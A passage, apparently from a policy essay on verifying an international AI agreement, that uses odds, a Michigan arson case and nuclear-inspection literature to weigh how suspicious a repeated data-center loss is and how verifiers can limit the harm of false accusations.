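An operator that reports a second disaster will attract more suspicion. Courts disagree about how much earlier accidents should count. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *People v. Mardlin* (2010), a man was accused of burning his own home. The majority allowed jurors to hear about an unusual number of earlier fires at property he owned or controlled, four in the previous 12 years. A dissent argued that those fires were too different from the house fire, and that the risk of unfair prejudice outweighed whatever they proved.

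Similarity between losses matters for data centers too, but it can make a second loss either more or less suspicious. Suppose the odds after an operator's first claim were 4 to 1 that it was honest. Suppose also that an honest operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of another such loss within five years, and that an operator which got away with concealment has a 1 in 10 chance of trying again. A second claim would then be 100 times more likely from a dishonest operator, and the chance that this operator was honest would fall to 4%. But if both buildings used the same faulty batteries, an honest operator's chance of a second fire might be 1 in 50, and the chance that this operator was honest would be 44%. Two fires with different causes that destroyed the same kind of record would be more suspicious.

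A false accusation can do more harm between states than between a regulator and a company. In Gan's example, a finding that one country has cheated leads the other to resume development, and both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. A mistaken finding could therefore destroy the agreement the verifier is meant to protect. Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar point about nuclear inspections. Medical and biological researchers can set their false-alarm rate by convention, but in international safeguards the rate has to take into account the serious consequences a false alarm can have for both the inspectors and the state.

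If there is an 80% chance that the state is honest, an accusation of concealment would be wrong four times out of five. It would be worth making only if missing a real violation did more than four times as much harm as accusing an innocent state. Some governments might accept that ratio for a gap that could hide a very dangerous model. Inspections and a temporary pause would usually be better, since the verifier can end them if the state turns out to be innocent.

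The odds don't measure how much harm each mistake would do. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA, where administrators wanted to use a single detection probability in place of judgments about states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The members of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide in advance how sure the verifier must be before it accuses anyone.

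The verifier can reduce the damage from its mistakes by raising its doubts in private first. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions used in arms control, where experts from each side try to clear up ambiguities before they become public disputes. If doubts remain, the verifier can announce what it can prove, that there was a fire and that 30 days of copies are missing, without alleging that anyone destroyed the records on purpose.
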